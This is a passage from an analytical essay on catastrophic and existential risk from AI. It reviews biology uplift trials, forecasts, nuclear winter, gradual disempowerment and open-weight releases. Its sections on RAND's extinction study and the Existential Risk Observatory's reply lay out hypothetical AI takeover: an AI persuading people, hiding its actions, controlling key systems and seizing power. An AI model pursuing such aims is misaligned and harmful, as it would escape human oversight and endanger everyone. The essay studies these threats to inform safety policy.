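The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than six others who had only the internet. But even their best procedure had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. The results are also noisy. People with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had to fit their 16 hours into three days instead of four.

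Anthropic also asks experts to rate how much help a model gives, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The median rating for Mythos Preview was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. These ratings look more like acceleration than uplift, though saving time on one part of a project could make the whole feasible for a small team.

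Anthropic tested its next major model, Claude Mythos 5, with an exercise in protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists, each worked with a person skilled at using language models. Two of the three non-specialist teams outscored every specialist team. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, while the teams spent 16 hours. With eight-hour working days, that would mean the teams worked about 36 times as fast on average.

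Anthropic took the result to mean that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team had the model, so the exercise could not show how large that advantage would have been without it. The time saved was also estimated rather than measured, and it covers only planning. In a separate trial with the same model, five teams wrote plans for a biological catastrophe, and reviewers found critical gaps in all of them.

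Anthropic repeated the rice exercise for its next model with five teams, and the specialists did slightly better. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, graders could not reliably tell specialist work from non-specialist work. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Together, the two exercises suggest that AI narrows the gap between a biologist and a specialist in a neighbouring field, which is different from turning a novice into a biologist.

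Two of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 gave it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the evidence on chemical and biological risk, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare experts a novel weapon would require. It objects that this judgement rests on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of it. The criticism is fair, because an average of three ratings this far apart means very little.

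Results for other companies' models are broadly similar. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI's model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

### Why tests, plans and laboratory work disagree

Models now do extremely well on many biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 22 percent. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that many such tests are close to saturated, the point at which they can no longer measure improvement. Yet in the laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better at completing the core tasks than those without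 it.

Part of the reason is that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include the relevant facts, which a novice may leave out. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and people who used the models more did not do better. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show skills that are hard to write down.

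People also have to recognise a model's mistakes. Models often gave the laboratory novices wrong answers about DNA assembly, so although the AI group ordered materials sooner than the internet group, it was no more likely to order the right ones. Similarly, Anthropic found that the testers of Mythos 5.1 who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while the others tended to carry them forward. This may be why experts can gain more from a model than novices, even though novices have more to learn.

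Most importantly, a project can fail because of one bad step, while a test gives credit for every correct answer. Anthropic's virus procedures show how large this effect could be. Suppose that each of the 18 possible failures occurs independently and with the same probability. If *m* is the average number of failures, the chance of avoiding all of them is:

(1 − *m*/18)<sup>18</sup>

With an average of 6.6 failures, the chance of a flawless procedure is about 0.03 percent. At 4.3 failures it is about 0.7 percent, and at 1.8, the level that Anthropic would consider notable, it is 15 percent. The average can fall by a third while almost every procedure still fails, and a further improvement can suddenly raise the success rate. These figures assume that failures are independent, which is unlikely in practice. If failures cluster on a few steps that everyone fails, the chance would stay near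 zero until a model solved those steps. Either way, a long run of failed plans would be poor evidence that the next model's plans would fail too.

### How strong is the case for concern?

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues argued that research on AI and biological danger was young, often speculative and weak in its methods. They thought the evidence available at the time did not show an immediate risk from either language models or specialised biological tools. They also asked researchers to set out a threat model (a specific account of who would do what with the AI) and test it.

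Hong and colleagues answered much of the complaint about methods by registering their plan in advance, assigning people at random and hiding the group assignments from the assessors. Their main result supports Peppin's scepticism about novices. Forecasts made before the trial were too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters gave median predictions of 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it. The 17 virologists among them knew the work best but overestimated novices' success the most, with medians of 30 and 40 percent.

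One reply to Peppin and colleagues is that the models have changed. A finding about GPT-4 does not show what a biologist could do with Mythos 5.1, and the differences in trials with trained scientists were insignificant in 2024 but significant in 2026. Another reply, from Zhang and colleagues, is that the burden of proof falls on developers and governments, who should either show that a model does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger safeguards before releasing it widely.

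The request for a threat model still seems right. Romero-Severson and colleagues also ask for one, because what counts as success depends on who the attacker is and what they want. The two laboratory trials recruited novices, but the clearest recent gains are among people with doctorates who were writing plans. A trial of trained biologists working in the laboratory would test the more worrying case. It would probably need fewer people than Hong and colleagues did, because a larger share would finish.

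### From uplift to the yearly chance of an epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how AI might change the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if language models had gained several capabilities, including the ability to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If those yearly chances stayed constant, the average wait for such an epidemic would fall from about 330 years to about 67.

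The fivefold increase is a forecast rather than a trial result, and it doesn't quite isolate the effect of AI. A world in which models can match top virologists would probably differ in other ways, such as having cheaper laboratory automation, and the experts may have included those differences in their answers. The forecast's condition also relies partly on a benchmark, and benchmark scores later turned out to be a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory.

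A later survey by Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about laboratory results instead. The forecasters' initial median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage was 0.3 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent. After they learned that AI had not helped more novices finish the laboratory work, the median fell to 0.2 percent. Most had overestimated the effect of AI, but fewer than half lowered their estimate of the probability of an outbreak.

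The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of the internet group. Their median estimate for the probability of an outbreak rose to 0.7 percent. It was 1.3 percent if half of the novices succeeded. The fivefold uplift in the first scenario only about doubled the estimated risk, which is plausible because the definition includes laboratory accidents and some attackers would already be skilled.

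### The other factors in the risk

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates harm from measurements of ability. In its scenario, AI lets an extra 10 percent of science graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, which would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

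GovAI's estimate comes from a model with six parameters: how many people have the resources, how many have the intent, whether they would succeed technically, whether an attack would work in practice, whether it would grow into an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. A trial of uplift mainly informs the estimate of technical success, and no trial can measure how many people want to start an epidemic. If AI doubled the chance of technical success while better policing halved the number of people who tried, the yearly chance of an epidemic would stay about the same.

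Trials that measure how much models help with attackers' tasks also don't measure how much the same models help defenders. A complete estimate would take the number of successful attacks that uplift adds and subtract the number that better defences prevent.

Uplift also doesn't measure how much harm each success causes. In the example with 1,000 novices and ten scientists, both groups added 0.3 expected successes, but a trained scientist might be able to cause much more harm than a novice. GovAI's figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths for each additional epidemic (12,000 divided by 0.0085), or about 0.02 percent of humanity. AI could make such epidemics several times as likely and still add very little to the chance of extinction, unless some of the additional attackers could cause a catastrophe thousands of times larger than the average.

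## Scale: whether the harm could end or cripple humanity

GovAI's figures imply that an average epidemic kills about one person in 6,000. The 1918 influenza pandemic, among the worst on record, killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, which was growing again within a few years. A harm must be much worse than this to meet the criterion of scale, either killing everyone or leaving survivors who can never rebuild.

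### From mass death to extinction

A disease that killed 99.99 percent of the about 8.2 billion people alive today would leave more than 800,000 survivors, as the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He thinks even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

| Share of people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
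| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

The death toll in the last row is only about 11 percent higher than in the first, but the number of survivors is 100,000 times smaller. Estimates of how many people a disaster would kill are therefore a poor guide to whether it would kill everyone.

A disease also has to reach people. If *N* is the population, *a* the share who catch the disease and *d* the share of those who die, then:

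survivors = *N* × (1 − *a* × *d*)

If 1 percent of people never catch a disease, 82 million survive even if it kills everyone it infects. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly argues that any catastrophe that caused extinction would have to kill nearly everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

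Humanity's chances of recovery depend partly on where the survivors are. If one person in 10,000 survived a pandemic at random, a small town would have one survivor and a city of 10 million would have about 1,000. Food would not run short at first. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), the world stores roughly nine months' supply. That would last so few people thousands of years if it didn't rot. Loneliness, injuries and the loss of skills would be harder to deal with. The same number of people on a few islands that the disease never reached would still have their families, farms and doctors, so their prospects would be much better.

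### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a RAND study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examined the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis.

The three chose this method partly because they doubted that numerical forecasts were much use to governments. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. A scenario had to end in extinction, so the collapse of society was not enough. They then examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

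They concluded that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Pandemics worried the RAND team more. Vermeer's article calls them a plausible extinction threat. The study itself, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, is more cautious. The team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that it "cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would still have to reach them.

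In the study, ordinary global warming didn't qualify as an extinction threat, since people could move, to the poles if necessary. The study does call deliberately heating the planet with gases far stronger than carbon dioxide "a true extinction threat" that could refute the hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental.

The clearest route to extinction that RAND found hardly depends on AI, and the team could not settle the pathogen case. This doesn't show that AI can't cause extinction, because three people looking at three dangers could have missed a convincing scenario. The study does give a good reason to doubt that extinction would happen by accident. In all three cases, the team found it implausible unless some actor was deliberately trying to cause it. If that is right, a laboratory leak or a nuclear war started by a false alarm could be a global catastrophe,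 but would probably not end the species.

RAND identified four things an AI would need:

1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or factories;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
4. the ability to carry on without people, because it would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse.

Vermeer says that an AI without all four would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that had them, perhaps unintentionally.

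A list of four conditions is less reassuring if the conditions tend to be met together. If each had a 10 percent chance of being met, the chance of all four would be 0.01 percent if they were independent, but 10 percent if they always occurred together. An AI that could run power stations and factories by itself would probably also be good at persuading people, so at least the three abilities are likely to be related. The aim might be more independent of the others.

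The fourth requirement currently seems to be the biggest obstacle. People run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips, and according to the study, this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down if enough of them died. An AI that killed its maintainers would soon stop working. But this protection depends on how much of the economy still needs human workers, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to reduce that need.

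Vermeer does not want to halt AI development, because people value its benefits highly and he considers the catastrophe highly uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. The first three would help whether the danger came from an AI, a government or a terrorist group. They would help much less against an AI that did not need to kill people quickly.

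### A system already in control

In its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory mainly objects that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and was enough to make the country surrender. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A comment under the post adds that the AI would not need to hurry, since it might have billions of years.

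If this is right, RAND's requirements become easier to meet. An AI that already ruled would not need to hide, and it could have people build the machines that would later replace them. It could also take as long as it needed to reach the isolated communities that make sudden extinction so difficult. It would still need the aim of causing extinction, and it would first have to gain control.

The reply gives less detail on how an AI would gain control, and the Dutch example makes it look too easy. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion by a much stronger army, so the 1,150 deaths were not the only reason the Dutch surrendered. They were also free again five years later. One commenter asked for a concrete strategy and pointed out that RAND had deliberately limited its question to methods capable of causing extinction.

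The Observatory also objects that an AI far more intelligent than people wouldn't be limited to the three methods RAND considered. That is fair, but it makes the claim very hard to test. The Observatory itself calls its scenario speculative and says that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it.

Part of the dispute is about which outcomes matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment, and examines why safeguards and recovery might fail, but it doesn't estimate a probability. RAND's calculations about human survival don't cover a permanent loss of control. Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, such a loss could be an existential catastrophe even if the AI never killed anyone, because people could no longer decide their own future.

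### Nuclear winter

RAND's view that nuclear war would leave survivors depends heavily on research into nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities would last longest in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, because rain can't wash it out there. From there it could spread around the world and ruin harvests even in countries that took no part in the war.

*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reviews estimates of the famine that nuclear war could cause. A war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12 percent in the first year. In the smaller scenarios, famine could threaten 1 to 2 billion people. In the largest scenario, a war between the United States and Russia would produce 150 million tonnes of smoke, and about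 6 billion people would die of hunger.

That last figure comes from a model that assumes international trade stops, but also that people waste no food, eat half of their livestock in the first year and use half of the crops meant for animal feed as food for themselves. In the model, each country then gives as many people as it can the minimum food needed for normal activity, and everyone else counts as starving. The model leaves out fallout and the loss of fertiliser, seeds and transport, so Robock and colleagues think it probably understates the harm.

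But even this estimate leaves about 2 billion of today's population alive, before subtracting those killed in the war itself. That is more than 2,000 times as many as would survive the disease that kills 99.99 percent of people. The model would have to be very far off for the famine to cause extinction directly.

In some scenarios the cooling exceeds that of the last ice age at its coldest, according to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). People survived that ice age with stone tools, but they had thousands of years to adapt. This cooling would begin within weeks, and nearly everyone alive now depends on farming. Brian Toon and Alan Robock are less reassured than RAND by the comparison with the dinosaurs. Their book *Earth in Flames* draws parallels between the dinosaurs' extinction and a potential human one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists'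 *Nuclear winter* (2026), though they stress that people can prevent human extinction.

Damage to the ozone layer would add to the harm without changing its scale much. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates up to 75,000 extra deaths in the century after the smaller war, and says that skin cancer would not be the main cause of death overall. The effects on crops and wild plants are still unknown.

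The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by the US Congress. The committee did no modelling of its own, and fallout was outside its remit. It proposed four scenarios for other scientists to model, ranging from a single detonation to an exchange of 2,000 warheads. These scenarios are much smaller than the ones researchers studied in the 1980s, when arsenals were larger.

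The National Academies committee found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well once they know how much smoke is in the atmosphere. They know much less about how a war would unfold, how modern cities would burn and how societies would react. These uncertainties compound. Suppose a forecast has six steps and each could be off by a factor of two. The result would be off by a factor of 64 if all the errors went in the same direction, and typically by a factor of between five and six if they were independent. The committee concluded that nobody can yet put precise numbers on the consequences of any given war.

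The main dispute is over how much smoke would reach the stratosphere. Jehn reports that estimates of how well cities burn lead to conclusions ranging from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed". Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that scientists have tended to divide by employer since the 1980s, with those at universities and civilian agencies mostly expecting severe cooling and those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubting it. In the first round of the debate, the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker. Edward Teller, who in 1942 had raised the possibility of igniting the atmosphere, answered that the climate effects were too uncertain to predict.

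Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have a stake in the answer, since severe nuclear winter would make a first strike self-defeating. That doesn't show they are wrong, but it is a reason to check their work, which is difficult because, as Jehn notes, their data and code are not easily available. There is also less independent evidence for severe effects than the number of papers suggests, because a small group of researchers has produced much of the work and many later studies reuse the same simulations. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

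What governments do afterwards may affect the death toll as much as the smoke does, and could determine whether 6 billion people die or far fewer. Some models assume that trade continues and that governments quickly move crops to warmer places and produce food from sources such as seaweed. In those models, many of the famine deaths, and possibly all of them, are preventable. Jehn sees cooperation as the main difficulty, because frightened governments might ban food exports, as several did during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008.

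### Collapse without recovery

RAND counted only extinction, so its result on nuclear war doesn't show whether such a war could be an existential catastrophe. On Bostrom's and Ord's broader definitions, a nuclear war that 2 billion people survived would be an existential catastrophe if civilisation never recovered.

A collapse could also lead to extinction later. According to the RAND study, a much smaller population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". Suppose the survivors had a 0.01 percent chance of dying out each year until they recovered. The total chance would be about 3 percent if recovery took 300 years and about 26 percent if it took 3,000. The yearly chance and the recovery times are invented, but they show why slow recovery is dangerous even if the risk in any one year is small.

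The likelihood of permanent collapse is very hard to judge. No worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so the past cases are all local, and people elsewhere carried on. Survivors would have libraries, scrap metal and domesticated crops that the first farmers lacked, but they would find much less coal and oil close to the surface. The claim that a war would kill 6 billion people needs separate evidence from the claim that the remaining 2 billion would never recover, and there is far more research on the first.

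### What forecasters expect

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts to estimate the chance of extinction directly. The participants spent months trying to change each other's minds. Clancy took his pandemic figures from this tournament.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. These are the median estimates for the period up to 2100. The experts for each named cause are specialists in that subject.

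| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to kill everyone, though the ratio of two medians need not match what any one person believed. For the superforecasters, the ratio is about 1 in 54 for nuclear war and 1 in 6 for AI. For the experts, it is about 1 in 15 for nuclear war and 1 in 4 for AI. Both groups seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction, which makes sense if an AI could look for survivors. In the three-factor formula, this corresponds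 to an unusually high endgame factor for AI.

For pathogens, by contrast, the experts thought a catastrophe was about four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but they thought extinction was 100 times as likely. Most of that gap concerns whether a terrible pandemic would reach the last isolated communities, the same question RAND couldn't settle.

### Why experts and superforecasters differ

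Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened before. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts of extinction should start from zero, since humanity has never died out. Our long survival is good evidence about natural dangers. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 0.1 percent chance of ending it in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be only about 5 percent, so the real risk per century is probably lower than 0.1 percent.

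The record is much weaker evidence about new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Even if they carried a 20 percent chance of extinction per century, far above any estimate in the table, humanity would still have had about an 83 percent chance of surviving those years. Survival so far is therefore almost no evidence against the experts' figures for nuclear war, let alone for AI. It also counts for less because nobody could have observed a past extinction of their own species.

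Experts tend to start from an account of how a disaster could happen, and a detailed account can make an unlikely event seem more likely than it is. People who already worry about a danger are also more likely to make a career of studying it. These two effects could explain some of the gap even if neither group knows more than the other.

The institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). After eight weeks of discussion, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent in the concerned group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. Their medians for very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 and 30 percent. This suggests that much of the dispute is about timing, as the sceptics mostly expected powerful AI to take longer and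 society to have more time to respond.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. The superforecasters' record is therefore a weaker reason to trust their low estimates of the risk from AI. The experts' estimates may still be wrong, because someone can underestimate AI's future abilities and also overestimate the chance that it will kill everyone.

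### How much the numbers can support

Newer statements are often vaguer. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that in September 2026, AI researchers publicly acknowledged a "non-zero" chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade, which could mean one in a million or one in two. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes one expert who goes much further and thinks complete disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not". That is a single person's judgement, and the expert had already published work arguing for it.

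Answers also depend on the wording of the question. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 percent. The survey asked other respondents about the same outcome, counting only cases that resulted from people being unable to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Because wording alone can make this much difference, it is unwise to read much into whether an estimate is 5 or 10 percent.

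Researchers also can't check these forecasts in the usual way. To test someone's 1 percent predictions, they need to collect about a hundred or more and count how many come true. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* suggests that forecasts may be reasonable up to about five years ahead but are almost useless for policy beyond that.

Some decisions come out the same across the whole range of estimates, so calling them "almost useless" goes a little too far. Taken at face value, a 0.38 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of about 31 million lives among people alive today, and a 3 percent chance is about 250 million. Either would justify spending far more on safety research than on most things governments fund. But the estimates don't determine whether to give up a technology's benefits to avoid the risk. Clancy's answer on pausing science could change depending on which group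 he believed, and no available evidence shows which group is right about extinction.

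## Irreversibility: whether the harm or the spread can be undone

People who are unsure how dangerous something is can often try it, watch what happens and stop if it goes badly. This doesn't work if nobody can recover from the harm, as with extinction or the permanent loss of civilisation. It also doesn't work once a capability has spread to so many people that nobody can take it back. A third kind of irreversibility occurs when a decision removes choices that people later wish they had kept. One kind doesn't imply the others. For example, a company that publishes a model can never recall it, but the model may do no lasting harm.

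### What recovery would take

After a collapse, survivors would have to grow food before their stores ran out, live close enough together to share work, and pass on skills before the people who had them died. They would also need the original danger to end. A nuclear war stops when the weapons are gone, but a disease that persisted in wild animals could strike each new settlement, and an AI system that still ran the power stations could keep people from using them.

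*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a 2020 analysis by Rodriguez for the view that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. That view is less reassuring if the cause of the disaster remains active.

Slow recovery is also different from no recovery. If survivors had not rebuilt after 200 years, they might still do so after 500. Nor does recovery require people to recreate today's institutions. On the account in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they only need to regain enough capacity and freedom for a worthwhile future. If *C* is a worldwide catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of avoiding every permanent loss after it, then:

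P(permanent loss) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent loss without *C*)

A lower *Q* doesn't always mean the world has become more dangerous. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe and one catastrophe in ten would be permanent. The first term, the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe, is then 1 percent. Now suppose better policing prevents most of the milder catastrophes, so the chance of a catastrophe falls to 4 percent, but one in five of those that remain would be permanent. *Q* has dropped from 90 to 80 percent, but the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe has also fallen, from 1 to 0.8 percent.

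### Many small harms

Most accounts of existential risk from AI involve a sudden disaster, such as a system that seizes control. Kasirzadeh calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society's ability to cope until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could have survived any one of these harms on its own. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

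A toy model shows how this could happen. Let *m* be the percentage of society's working capacity that is lost, and let new harms destroy *h* points a year. People repair up to a tenth of the damage each year, but they repair less as the damage grows, because the damaged institutions are the ones doing the repairs:

yearly change in *m* = *h* − 0.1 × *m* × (1 − *m*/100)

If the yearly harm, *h*, is 2 points, the damage settles at about 28 points, and society keeps functioning, though impaired. If *h* is 3, the damage keeps growing until everything stops working, because repairs can't exceed 2.5 points a year. Even when *h* is 2, a shock that pushed the damage past about 72 points would start a collapse. A modest increase in yearly harm, or one bad year, could therefore be enough to cause collapse.

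One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Although the pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, it gives little reason to think people can't recover from it. World output passed its 2019 level in 2021, and the connections that carried the virus also carried vaccines.

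Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who see their institutions failing may strike, vote for new leaders or ban the technology. In the toy model, doubling the repair rate would raise the harm society could absorb from 2.5 to 5 points a year. Accumulative risk therefore depends on people failing to respond as well as on the harms, and Kasirzadeh gives less evidence for that failure than for the harms.

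### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control of their future without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. About 60 percent of American output goes to labour, and wages let workers buy what firms sell. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. A state funded by oil revenue needs its citizens less and tends to listen to them less.

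Firms and governments look after people partly because they need their work. If AI did most of that work, they would lose much of this reason. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to a faster rival, and states would face similar pressure from other states. Parents and employers would also invest less in skills that they expected AI to replace.

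Fixing the problem in one place could make it worse elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they depend on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. At first they might be richer than today while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the extreme case, Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to meet basic needs.

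The loss might be permanent because the old remedies depend on people being needed. Strikes work when employers want labour, and revolts can succeed when soldiers change sides. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which ordinary institutions can't rebuild lost human expertise because it would cost too much compared with using AI. Nobody has measured where such a threshold would lie. Rebuilding might also still be possible at great expense, since governments sometimes pay enormous sums for independence from a supplier. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that many sensible decisions to delegate could together leave humanity less able both to choose its goals and to achieve them.

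*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, raises several objections to the gradual disempowerment argument. People would still own companies and land. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax them. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would also have strong reasons to keep control, and honest AI advisers could warn them in time. The notes therefore rate two other dangers as more likely, that a few people gain extreme power or that AI systems work against their owners. They estimate that each is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment.

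This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it does little to reassure people outside the small group that kept it. Permanent rule by that group could still be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Ownership is also less secure than it sounds, because it depends on courts and police. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but they couldn't if nobody wanted human labour.

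The notes also argue that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. Jedlička expects them to do so, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI and other issues in 2023. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI in different ways, so people might keep their influence in one place after losing it in another. However, the Luddites lost, and time helps only while people still have the means to act. The direction that Kulveit and colleagues describe seems plausible, but its permanence is harder to believe because every country would have to move in that direction and never reverse course.

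### Published papers and published models

Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team couldn't have taken back its 1939 papers on fission once they were published. Publishing an open-weight model is just as irreversible. Suppose 1,000 people download it, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of deleting it on request. The chance that every copy disappears is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004 percent.

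A model can do more for its recipient than a paper can. Physicists who read about fission still had to understand the result and work out how to use it. A downloaded model can explain a paper, answer questions about it and write software, and its new owner can retrain it for purposes that the developer refused to support. Unlike scientific results, models also become outdated, and few people will want a model from 2026 once much better ones are free. But the old model's abilities don't shrink, so the release that first makes a dangerous ability available to everyone matters more than later releases of similar models.

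Permanence benefits legitimate users too. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and no company or foreign government can later cut it off. Independent researchers can examine the model and repeat each other's experiments. A rule against irreversible release would also prevent these benefits.

In late 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. If a company finds a dangerous ability in a new closed model and restricts access, defenders have roughly that long before an open model is likely to offer something similar. The value of the delay depends on how quickly they can prepare:

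time exposed = time needed for the defence − delay

If the delay is six months, a software company that needs four months to repair its products can finish before the ability spreads. Health services that need 18 months to stockpile protective equipment are exposed for 12 months instead of 18. If the defence takes five years to build, the delay removes only a tenth of the exposure.

These delays are best cases. The delay begins when the closed model gains the ability, so if testers take three months to notice it, half of a six-month delay has gone. Thieves could steal the closed model and end the delay at once. A gap in average test scores may not match the gap in any one dangerous ability. But once a good defence is in place, the spread may do little harm, even though it can't be undone.

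### The value of keeping a choice open

Some decisions are hard to reverse because later ones build on them. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks. Every mile of track laid afterwards made a change more expensive. He thinks early choices about AI, including whether to publish models, could have similarly lasting effects.

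In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution. They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knew how valuable it would be if left alone. Development can't be undone, so preserving the area has the added value of letting people decide later, when they know more. This is now usually called option value.

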